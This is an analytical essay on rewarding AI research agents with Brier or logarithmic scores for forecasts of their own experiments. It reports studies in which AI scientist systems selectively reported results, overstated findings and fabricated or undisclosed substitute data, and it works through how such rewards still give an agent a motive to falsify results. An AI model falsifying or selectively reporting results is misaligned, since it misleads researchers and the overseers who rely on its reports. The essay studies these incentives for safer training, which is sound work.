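# Rewarding AI research agents for calibrated predictions of their own experimental results

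## The proposal and the scoring rules behind it

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. It is usually a large language model with tools for searching the literature and for writing and running code. Developers train such models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge gives each attempt a score, called the training reward, and an update makes the behaviour that earned high scores more frequent.

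One proposal for training research agents is to have the agent state the probability of a particular result before each experiment, then reward it according to how accurate that probability was, whether or not the result was exciting. The proposal responds to a worry about the more obvious approach of rewarding good results.

Rewarding good results does work, within limits. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposed ideas for machine learning experiments, a computer ran them, and the measured outcome was the reward. In one of the two test settings, the average accuracy of the ideas rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not improve. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a small model that learned from 1,500 research ideas with known outcomes. The median score of its ideas, on that project's own scale,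 rose from 41 before any training to 84 after the model imitated examples and 106 after reinforcement learning. Both projects based the reward on each idea's measured performance, so the model had no written report to embellish.

A full research agent also decides which runs to keep, which statistic to compute and what to write. Suppose it tests a useless method in twenty slightly different versions, and each test independently has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If positive findings earn reward, the agent can earn it by reporting only a version that showed an effect, and every number in its report will be true. Training makes behavior that earns reward more frequent, so selective reporting will become more common even if nobody plans it.

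Scientists call the practice p-hacking, which means searching through many analyses until one looks significant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates how much room there is for it. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 defensible specifications, which varied the model, the prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each extra specification took seconds and cost pennies, whereas a psychologist with human participants would run out of money long before finding a specification that gave the desired result.

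### What AI scientist systems do with their results

The most direct test of selective reporting is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). They examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented the task of classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

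Both systems produce several candidate experiments and choose which one to pursue or report with an internal scoring step. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. (Researchers tune a method on training and validation data and keep the test data for a final check.) Then they reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best validation result now had the worst test result. A selection step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

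| System | Chose the candidate with the best validation results: original scores | Same candidate: inverted test scores | Chose the candidate with the worst validation results: original scores | Same candidate: inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. The shift is not fraud, and a careful person who saw strong validation scores beside a weak test score would also hesitate. But a system that picks its candidate by test score inflates the results it reports, for the same reason that the luckiest of twenty versions looks better than it is.

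In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so an honest method could reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its twenty runs. It had worked on a subsample or on a synthetic dataset it had created, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention the substitution. It had not accessed the test data. The team also found no sign that either system deliberately picked the more flattering of two metrics.

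These problems are hard to catch by reading only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the projects, and it was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. A training reward that depends on the paper alone would have the same weakness.

Other evaluations found worse results. The survey in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also warns that almost all such evidence rests on expert review or on a single AI judge. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes agents that claimed success after clear experimental failures and then overstated limited results when they wrote the paper. It suggests the cause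 is training that rewards models for being agreeable. This is plausible, but the four attempts did not test it.

Two case studies with newer models provide contrary evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had original authors grade the results. Both of the agents' papers failed, but the team read the raw model calls and code and found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments or data to make their conclusions more compelling. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them for negative results as the evidence came in. Seven of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. In a further run, an agent using GPT-5.6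 Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

That record has some flaws. Five times a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was itself close to gaming the task, and one grader wrote that the results looked like the product of "post hoc choices". The record also covers only two research questions.

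More important for the proposal, nobody was training these agents on positive findings while they worked. Kirgis and colleagues observed encouraging behaviour from particular models asked for a good paper, but their study cannot show what thousands of rounds of reward for positive results would do to the same models. Luo and colleagues come closer, because the scoring step inside each system acts as a small reward for good outcomes, and it did favour the flattering candidate. The case for a different reward therefore rests on what a reward for positive results would teach agents, even if today's agents do not habitually fabricate results.

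### The procedure

The alternative runs as follows, with an invented example.

1. **Register an event.** The agent writes down a yes-or-no statement about a result, naming the statistic and the threshold: "Averaged over five training runs, method A beats method B on this test set by at least 2 percentage points."
2. **State a probability.** The agent gives its forecast *p* that the registered event will occur, say 0.7.
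3. **Freeze both.** The system stores the event and the forecast where the agent cannot change them.
4. **Run the experiment.** The executor, which may be the agent itself or someone else, carries out what the agent registered.
5. **Decide the outcome.** A program or an independent judge compares the statistic with the threshold and records *x* = 1 if the event occurred and *x* = 0 if it did not.
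6. **Score the forecast.** A formula turns *p* and *x* into the reward.

If method A wins by only 1.3 points, the event has not occurred, and the agent scores poorly for predicting 0.7. It would have scored well with the same disappointing result if it had predicted 0.2. The closest published protocol is in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which follows nearly the same steps to evaluate research agents but does no training.

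The first and third steps resemble preregistration, which Vaccaro defines as publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. Clinical trials adopted it before psychology did, and the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million entries. Psychology followed after a large project in 2015 repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions found them. Preregistered studies since then have tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration curbs selective reporting.

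An ordinary preregistration records that a researcher will test whether A beats B, and how, but it need not include the probability the researcher assigns to that result. Without that probability, nobody can score the researcher's judgement afterwards. The forecast adds it, but the statistic and threshold must still be preregistered, because an agent that could adjust them after seeing the data could make almost any forecast look good.

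Several groups have called for preregistration of research that AI systems carry out or take part in. Vaccaro offers a template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, with fields for the exact model version, the full prompts and the number of prompts the researcher tried first. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, want a central repository for every hypothesis an AI system generates. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that preregistration should be mandatory across AI research, where publication venues have not required it.

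These schemes can be gamed when experiments are easy to run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can query a released language model at any time, so they can run the analysis, see the result and "preregister" it afterwards. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which nobody can query yet. A forecasting agent could cheat in the same way. If it can secretly run the experiment before stating its probability, its forecasts will be very accurate, but the score won't measure its ability to predict. The freeze therefore has to come before the agent has any access to the data.

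Some systems already have their agents commit to predictions, without rewarding them for accuracy. EvoSCM, a discovery system that represents its hypotheses as causal models, predicts what each hypothesis implies before an experiment runs. Its performance fell notably when its developers let it see the outcome first. *EvoSCM* (2026) attributes the benefit of committing first to making each experiment an unambiguous test, rather than to improving the individual predictions. The agents in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) attach a prior belief to every hypothesis they propose, and every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". This could reflect excellent forecasting or a tendency to find what they expect, and readers cannot tell which from the recorded beliefs unless something independent of the agents decides the outcomes.

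### Where the idea comes from

The idea of paying people to be right about science is decades old. The economist Robin Hanson dates his version to the autumn of 1988, and acknowledges in *Idea Futures* (1996) that others had published similar ones before him. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complains that academic institutions tend to reward being popular when they should reward being right, and proposes a betting market on scientific questions. Scientists would "stake their reputation" on claims, the careful and honest would gain at the expense of the careless, and the market would show the current consensus as it changed. Funders could pay for answers to a question without having to pick the people or the methods. The journal version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), mostly discusses possible problems with the scheme and concludes only that the idea still seems plausible.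 According to Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015), Hanson's paper inspired the economists who set up a market on which psychology findings would replicate.

The other precursor collects forecasts without betting. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) observed that readers judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, yet nobody systematically records what experts expected beforehand. Once the result is out, hindsight makes it seem obvious. They proposed collecting forecasts before results arrive and listed three benefits: better interpretation of results, less bias against null results, and better predictions and experimental designs. The second benefit is the relevant one for research agents. A null result looks dull by itself, but it is newsworthy if most experts had forecast a large effect. The platform that grew out of the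 proposal asks researchers, and sometimes policymakers or the public, to fill in a prediction survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes. As Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* explains, researchers running a study may look at the forecasts first and change what they measure.

The proposal for research agents takes the idea of rewarding accurate forecasts from Hanson, and the idea of collecting them before the study from DellaVigna and colleagues. It differs in that the forecaster also chooses the experiment and often runs it, whereas most people who bet in a market or answer a survey have no part in the experiment.

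No published work appears to have trained a research agent in this way on experiments of its own design, though parts of the proposal have been tried separately. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a model learned to forecast whether disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on cells, in real biological experiments that other people had designed and run. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a forecast score as the reward, but for events in the wider world. The agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) forecast the results of their own actions, but in task environments such as text-based games, not in research. Judging by the studies that *Predictive Credit* (2026) lists, AI forecasts of scientific experiments have mostly been used for evaluation. The argument for the full proposal therefore relies on theory for now, starting with the formula in step six.

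### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The simplest candidate formula is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (*p* − *x*)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Putting a minus sign in front turns the score into a reward. *FutureWorld* does this, and gives −1, the worst possible value, to an agent that fails to produce a valid probability.

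The scoring rule squares the gap between forecast and outcome because an unsquared penalty would encourage the agent to overclaim. Suppose the agent believes an event has probability 0.7. Under the unsquared penalty, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.3. For every belief except 0.5, the best report is either 0 or 1.

The squared gap does not have this defect, and the proof is short. Let *q* be the agent's true belief that the event will occur and *p* the forecast it reports. With probability *q* the penalty is (1 − *p*)², and with probability 1 − *q* it is *p*². The expected penalty is

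*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The agent has no control over the last term, *q*(1 − *q*), which depends only on its belief. The other term is a square and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the agent does best only by reporting its actual belief. Reporting a different probability raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.8 adds 0.01 and reporting 1 adds 0.09.

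A scoring rule with this property is called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and remains so if the designer adds a constant to the reward or multiplies it by a positive number, which gives some freedom in setting the scale. The proof assumes that the agent's report doesn't affect *q*, which may not hold when the agent runs its own experiments.

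The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of log *p* if the event occurs and log(1 − *p*) if it does not. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it does not. This rule is also strictly proper. The expected reward is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), and its slope in *p*, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is positive below *p* = *q*, zero there and negative above it. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss on which developers train language models to predict text.

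In practice, the two scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible result under the Brier score is −1. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't occur earns −4.6, and a forecast of 1 earns minus infinity. This strongly discourages false certainty. But in training, one overconfident forecast could outweigh everything else the agent did, so a designer who uses the logarithmic score would probably keep forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1.

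### The expected score of an honest forecaster

These two rules belong to a large family, and a single curve describes each member. Write *G*(*q*) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes *q* and says so. For the Brier score, taken as a reward, the proof above gives

*G*(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*).

This is a U-shaped curve. It is 0 at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, where the forecaster is certain, and falls to −0.25 at *q* = 0.5. For the logarithmic score, *G*(*q*) = *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), which is also U-shaped and falls to −0.69 at *q* = 0.5.

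A scoring rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex *G*, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy gave a general characterisation in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the theory in 2007.

For a yes-or-no event, a graph shows why. The report *p* is fixed, and the true belief *q* varies along the horizontal axis. The expected score is *q* times the reward if the event occurs plus 1 − *q* times the reward if it does not, so its graph is a straight line. The line meets the curve *G* at *q* = *p*, where the report is honest. Under a proper rule, a dishonest report never has a higher expected score than an honest one, so the line never rises above *G*. Because this holds for every *p*, each point of *G* has a straight line that touches the curve there and otherwise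 stays at or below it, and only convex curves have that property.

The construction also runs backwards. Draw any smooth convex curve, take the tangent at *p*, and read off its height at the two ends:

- reward if the event occurs: *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*)
- reward if it does not: *G*(*p*) − *pG*′(*p*)

Here *G*′(*p*) is the slope of the curve at *p*. For the Brier curve at *p* = 0.7, the height is −0.21 and the slope is 0.4. The formulas give −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49, the same two numbers as before, now with a minus sign.

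A misreport lowers the agent's expected score by the vertical distance between the curve and the tangent, so a designer can penalize misreports most heavily at particular probabilities by making the curve bend most sharply there. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the logarithmic curve bends most sharply near 0 and 1, which suits cases where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand is important. However, both curves are highest at the ends, so an honest agent's expected score is highest on experiments whose results it can already predict with certainty.

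### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

People often describe the aim of such training as calibration, meaning that events to which the agent gives a probability of 0.7 should occur about 70% of the time. Rewarding calibration directly fails, and splitting the average Brier score into parts shows why.

For example, suppose an agent forecasts one event in each of ten experiments. It gives a probability of 0.7 to five of the events, and three of them occur. It gives 0.3 to the other five, and one occurs. Four of the ten events occur, so the base rate is 0.4. The squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes add up to 1.25 for the first five and 0.85 for the rest, so the average Brier score is 2.10 / 10 = 0.21.

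Now sort the experiments into groups with the same forecast *p*. Write *f* for the frequency with which events in a group occurred and *b* for the base rate. The algebra from the proof of properness works here too, with the frequency *f* in place of the belief *q*, and the average score within a group is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, and rearranging the last term yields

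Brier score = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first term measures miscalibration. In the example, the agent said 0.7 where the frequency was 0.6 and 0.3 where it was 0.2, so it was off by 0.1 in each group and the term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that occur from those that do not. The group frequencies of 0.6 and 0.2 each lie 0.2 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. It is subtracted, so it counts in the agent's favour. The last term, uncertainty, is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and no forecaster can change it once the ten experiments are fixed. The sum is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, as it should be.

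Other forecasters could have faced the same ten experiments:

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 for the same groups | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 for the four that occur, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which experiments are more likely to succeed, and anyone who knew the base rate could make them. A reward for calibration alone would score it the same as the clairvoyant in the last row and higher than the agent in the first row, whose forecasts were somewhat informative. The Brier score ranks all four sensibly.

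Foster and Hart (2023) give an even starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another predicts 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

Real forecasts usually have some resolution, but not much. The Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 2 results* describes a contest to predict which published claims would replicate. Confidence scores in the second round separated successes from failures better than the first round's did, but most of the scores still overlapped, and the claims that failed were scored too high.

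A forecaster can be calibrated without even knowing the base rate. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose any sequence of events. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can ruin its calibration by making the event occur exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. But if the forecaster can choose between nearby probabilities by a random draw that Nature cannot foresee, there is a method that brings the stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, whatever the sequence. The method uses only past forecasts and outcomes and requires no knowledge of the subject. Good calibration over a long run therefore does not prove that the forecaster understands the subject, which is why Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of the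 calibration score.

A calibration reward would also encourage dishonesty. Calibration is measured over a whole record of forecasts, so errors can cancel. Suppose the events to which an agent gave a probability of 0.7 have occurred less than 70% of the time. The agent can improve its record by reporting 0.7 for an experiment it is certain will succeed. A Brier reward scores each forecast separately, so the same lie incurs a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09, with no offsetting gain.

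*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the usual measure in machine learning, but compares methods by proper scores, because a constant forecast at the base rate can bring the calibration error to zero. Proper scores still need careful interpretation, since a forecaster that starts out badly overconfident can improve its Brier score a good deal just by learning the base rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the agent's steps succeeded 5.7% of the time. Its average confidence fell during training from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and much of the improvement in its Brier score came from that drop.

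An agent can get a perfect calibration score by predicting the base rate for every experiment. Under a proper score, earning more than that prediction would on the same experiments requires working out which of them will succeed. The reward for a research agent must therefore be a proper score, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, with calibration kept as a diagnostic.

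## Does the reward stop depending on which result occurs?

A proper score seems to make an agent indifferent to its results. A null result earns as much as a discovery if the agent saw it coming, so the agent should gain nothing by passing one off as the other. But "indifferent" can mean three things here, and the claim holds for only one of them:

- Before it forecasts, the agent expects to earn as much from a hypothesis it thinks probably false as from one it thinks probably true. This holds for the Brier and logarithmic scores.
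- After it has forecast, the agent earns the same however the experiment turns out. No strictly proper rule achieves this, except for at most one value of the forecast.
- The agent expects to earn the same from every experiment it could run. This is false, because an honest agent's expected score is highest where it is nearly certain of the result.

An agent's "motive" to do something here means only that doing it earns more reward, so training makes the agent do it more often.

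### Before the forecast

Suppose an agent honestly reports a probability of 0.8 for one hypothesis and 0.2 for another. Its expected Brier reward for a reported probability *q* is −*q*(1 − *q*), which is −0.16 for both hypotheses. The expected logarithmic score is also the same for both, at −0.50.

The total penalties are also equal over a run of experiments. If the agent tests ten hypotheses like the first and eight succeed, its penalties add up to 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60. If it tests ten like the second and two succeed, they add up to 2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04, which is also 1.60. A bonus of one point per positive result would have given the agent 8 points for the first set and 2 for the second. The forecast score improves on that bonus because the agent can test a method it expects to fail without lowering its score.

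An honest forecaster's expected score, *G*, is the same whether it gives the event a probability of *q* or 1 − *q*. The agent's score therefore doesn't depend on which way round it words the registered event. A forecast of 0.8 that method A will beat method B by 2 points earns the same score as a forecast of 0.2 that it won't, whatever happens. Gneiting and Raftery call such rules symmetric. They also mention Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately. Any strictly convex *G*, symmetric or not, yields a strictly proper rule.

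A designer can lose this kind of indifference without noticing. Suppose only one registered event in ten occurs, and the designer subtracts from the agent's Brier reward the reward of a forecaster who always says 0.1. This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding forecasts anybody could make. The honest agent's expected reward becomes (*q* − 0.1)², which is 0.49 for the hypothesis it believes at 0.8 and 0.01 for the one it believes at 0.2. The agent now expects far more reward from the probable hypothesis than from the improbable one. The rule is still strictly proper, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, class two rules that differ only by an amount that depends on the outcome as equivalent. Such rules give the same incentive to report honestly, but they can give an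 agent quite different preferences among hypotheses.

### After the forecast

Suppose the agent has registered its event and fixed its forecast at 0.8. Under the Brier score it loses 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, so its reward is 0.60 higher if the event occurs. With a forecast of 0.2, its reward would be 0.60 higher if the event did not occur. We can define the agent's stake in the result as its reward if the registered event occurs minus its reward if it does not, with the forecast already fixed.

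The stake has a simple general form. The height of the tangent to *G* at *p* is the reward if the event occurs at its right end, and the reward if it does not at its left end. The ends are one unit apart, so the difference in height is simply the slope:

stake in the result = *G*′(*p*).

For the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p*, and the stake is 2*p* − 1. For the logarithmic score, the stake is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

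| Forecast | Stake under the Brier score | Stake under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −4.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

A positive stake means the agent earns more reward if the event occurs, and a negative stake means it earns more if the event does not occur. The stake stays between −1 and 1 under the Brier score but has no limit under the logarithmic score.

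A strictly proper rule can make the stake zero for at most one forecast. Such a rule needs a strictly convex *G*, and the stake is the slope of *G*, which always rises and so is zero at most once. To show this without calculus, suppose the stake were zero at both 0.3 and 0.6. Each forecast would then earn a fixed sum whatever happened. If one forecast earned more, the agent would never report the other one, even when it believed that forecast. If the sums were equal, the agent could swap one forecast for the other without losing any reward. Either way, the rule would not be strictly proper. Under the usual rules, the agent is indifferent to the result only when it forecasts 0.5, the least informative forecast it can give.

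The stake is in fact what keeps the agent honest. Write *r*(*p*) for the reward when the event does not occur and *s*(*p*) for the stake. An agent that believes *q* and reports *p* expects to earn *r*(*p*) + *q* *s*(*p*). Take any two forecasts *p*₁ and *p*₂, and add the cost of reporting *p*₂ while believing *p*₁ to the cost of reporting *p*₁ while believing *p*₂. The *r* terms cancel, which leaves

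total cost of the two misreports = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*s*(*p*₂) − *s*(*p*₁)).

With the Brier score and forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, each misreport lowers the expected score by 0.36. The two penalties add up to 0.72, which equals the right-hand side, 0.6 × 1.2. If a designer makes the stakes for the two forecasts nearly equal, misreporting barely lowers the expected reward. Dividing every reward by ten divides both the stakes and the penalty for misreporting by ten. The reward for a given forecast has to depend on the result, because only the result can show that the forecast was bad.

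A designer can shift all the stakes by the same amount. Subtracting the score of a forecaster who always says 0.1 turns the Brier stake into 2(*p* − 0.1), which is zero at 0.1 and 1.40 at 0.8. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) use such a shift for an employee who decides how hard to work and whose manager forecasts how long the task will take, partly from what the employee says. The effect of a later finish on the employee's score is the slope of *G* at the forecast plus the slope of an added term that depends only on the finishing time. They choose the added term so that finishing later never raises the score, whatever the forecast. A bonus for success could do something similar for a research agent, but it would again reward positive results.

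When someone controls the outcome, the difference in payment between results can be enough to change their decision. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worker who must say in advance how likely she is to take a photograph by day rather than by night. She plans to work by day if it is sunny, by night if it rains, and to toss a coin if it is cloudy. Given the weather forecast, this makes daytime 80% likely, and she says so. The scoring rule, which is also strictly proper, then pays her 4.85 for a daytime photograph and 1.21 for one at night. If the morning is cloudy, either time is worth 5 to her before the payment, so day is worth 9.85 in total and night 6.21. She therefore goes out by day instead of tossing the coin. This raises the chance of a daytime photograph to 90%, which makes her honest declaration of 80% wrong.

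Oka and colleagues want this sort of effect because a company that plans around its workers' declarations benefits when the workers keep to them. In a laboratory, the same effect would bias experiments towards whatever the experimenter had predicted.

### Where the argument against fabrication fails

The claim that forecast scoring removes the motive to fabricate can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

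1. Training gives an agent a motive to falsify a result only if changing the reported result can raise its reward.
2. A symmetric forecast score does not favour positive results over negative ones.
3. If a reward does not favour positive results, changing the reported result cannot raise it. **This premise is false.**
4. Therefore, training on a symmetric forecast score gives the agent no motive to falsify results.

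The second premise describes the agent's position before it forecasts. Fabrication happens later, when the agent is running or reporting the experiment and can no longer change its forecast. An agent that gave success a probability of 0.8 and then got a disappointing result can raise its reward from −0.64 to −0.04 by reporting success instead. That incentive remains even if another agent, or the same agent on another day, would have gained just as much by falsely reporting a null result.

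The other two premises also have limits. The first covers only motives that come from this reward, and an agent may still have a habit of overclaiming from earlier training. The second holds only if the forecast score is the whole reward. If a judge also grades the finished paper and prefers exciting findings, positive results will again earn more reward.

The theory of scoring rules does not guarantee what the third premise assumes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event. Most later work makes the same assumption, usually without stating it. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts but not for an agent's predictions about its own experiments.

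### Three rewards compared

The forecast score can still be better than the alternatives. The table compares it with a bonus for positive results and a fixed payment for any completed experiment. The bonus and the Brier score both have a range of one unit, so their stakes are comparable.

| Reward | If the event occurs | If it does not | Stake in the result | Does accurate forecasting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
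| Bonus for a positive result | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Fixed payment | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Brier score, forecast 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Brier score, forecast 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| Brier score, forecast 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.60 | Yes |

The bonus always favours the positive result. Luo and colleagues found a similar bias towards good test scores in the scoring steps they tested. Bisht and colleagues expect automated research to increase selective reporting by orders of magnitude and to produce confirmatory results faster than peer review can handle them.

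The fixed reward is the only one of the three that gives the agent no stake in which result occurs, but the agent learns nothing from it, because a careful experiment earns no more than a careless one. If the designer also penalizes computing time, the agent maximizes its reward by inventing the data.

The forecast score rewards the agent for learning what will happen, but it also gives the agent a motive to make the reported result match its forecast, whether it predicted success or failure. An agent that gave a method a 10% chance of working scores 0.80 more if the method fails than if it works, so falsifying a null result can now increase its reward, which it never does under the bonus. Prediction markets have the same problem. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage.

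Readers of ordinary science have learned to be suspicious of striking positive findings. With agents trained on forecast scores, they would have to be suspicious of any result, positive or null, that agrees with a confident forecast. They could at least see from the frozen forecast which result the agent stood to gain from, and roughly by how much.

To compare how strongly each reward motivates falsification, suppose an agent forecasts honestly and then falsifies every result that would lower its reward. Under the bonus, it falsifies every negative result and gains 1 each time. Under the Brier score, it falsifies only the results it considered less likely than not, and gains the stake each time.

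| True probability of the event | Gain per falsified result: bonus | Gain per falsified result: Brier score | Average gain per experiment: bonus | Average gain per experiment: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Under the Brier score, the more confident an agent's forecast, the more it gains by falsifying a result that contradicts it. But a well-calibrated agent's confident forecasts seldom fail, so it seldom has the chance to gain this way. The average gain from falsifying peaks at 0.125, for events with a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. Under the bonus, the average gain is largest for improbable results, which make up much of exploratory research. Judged by average gain, the Brier score considerably weakens the motive to falsify compared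 with the bonus, especially for improbable hypotheses, but does not remove it.

That comparison makes the forecast score look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes the agent is calibrated, but an overconfident agent gets far more unwelcome results. If an agent says 0.9 for events that occur 60% of the time, falsifying the failures raises its score by an average of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 per experiment. Second, it assumes the agent forecasts as if it will report honestly, but an agent that expects to control the result can score higher by forecasting near-certainty from the start.

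An agent gains the most reward by falsifying results that contradict a confident forecast. If the forecaster is any good, these results are surprising, so they are the ones other researchers most need to hear about. The averages don't show this further problem.

### If the agent cannot touch the experiment

A defender of forecast scoring can reply that a stake is harmless when the forecaster can't influence the result. A meteorologist who gives an 80% chance of rain also has a stake of 0.60 under the Brier score. She may well hope for rain, but she can't cause it. Oka and colleagues make the same distinction between forecasting the weather and forecasting one's own actions. On this view, the stake is also harmless for a research agent that controls neither the data nor the analysis.

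The reply is correct, and the arrangement it describes is practical. In Kanke's evaluation, separate executors who never saw the forecasts ran the experiments, and a clean rerun on another machine determined whether each registered event had occurred. The arrangement hides the forecasts from the executors because a forecast can influence events when people read it. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money.

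An agent that cannot touch the data or the analysis cannot fabricate a result, whether it is rewarded for positive results or for accurate forecasts. If it is rewarded for positive results, though, it still has a reason to register easy thresholds and avoid hypotheses likely to fail. With a symmetric forecast score, it loses nothing by testing a hypothesis it expects to fail, and it gains by stating the probability accurately. Those are good reasons to use the score, but they are different from the usual reason, which is to prevent fabrication.

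Research agents are attractive partly because one system can take a question from hypothesis to report, and separation also gives up that advantage. An agent that writes its own code and decides which runs have failed has a lot of control over the result, even if it never fabricates data.

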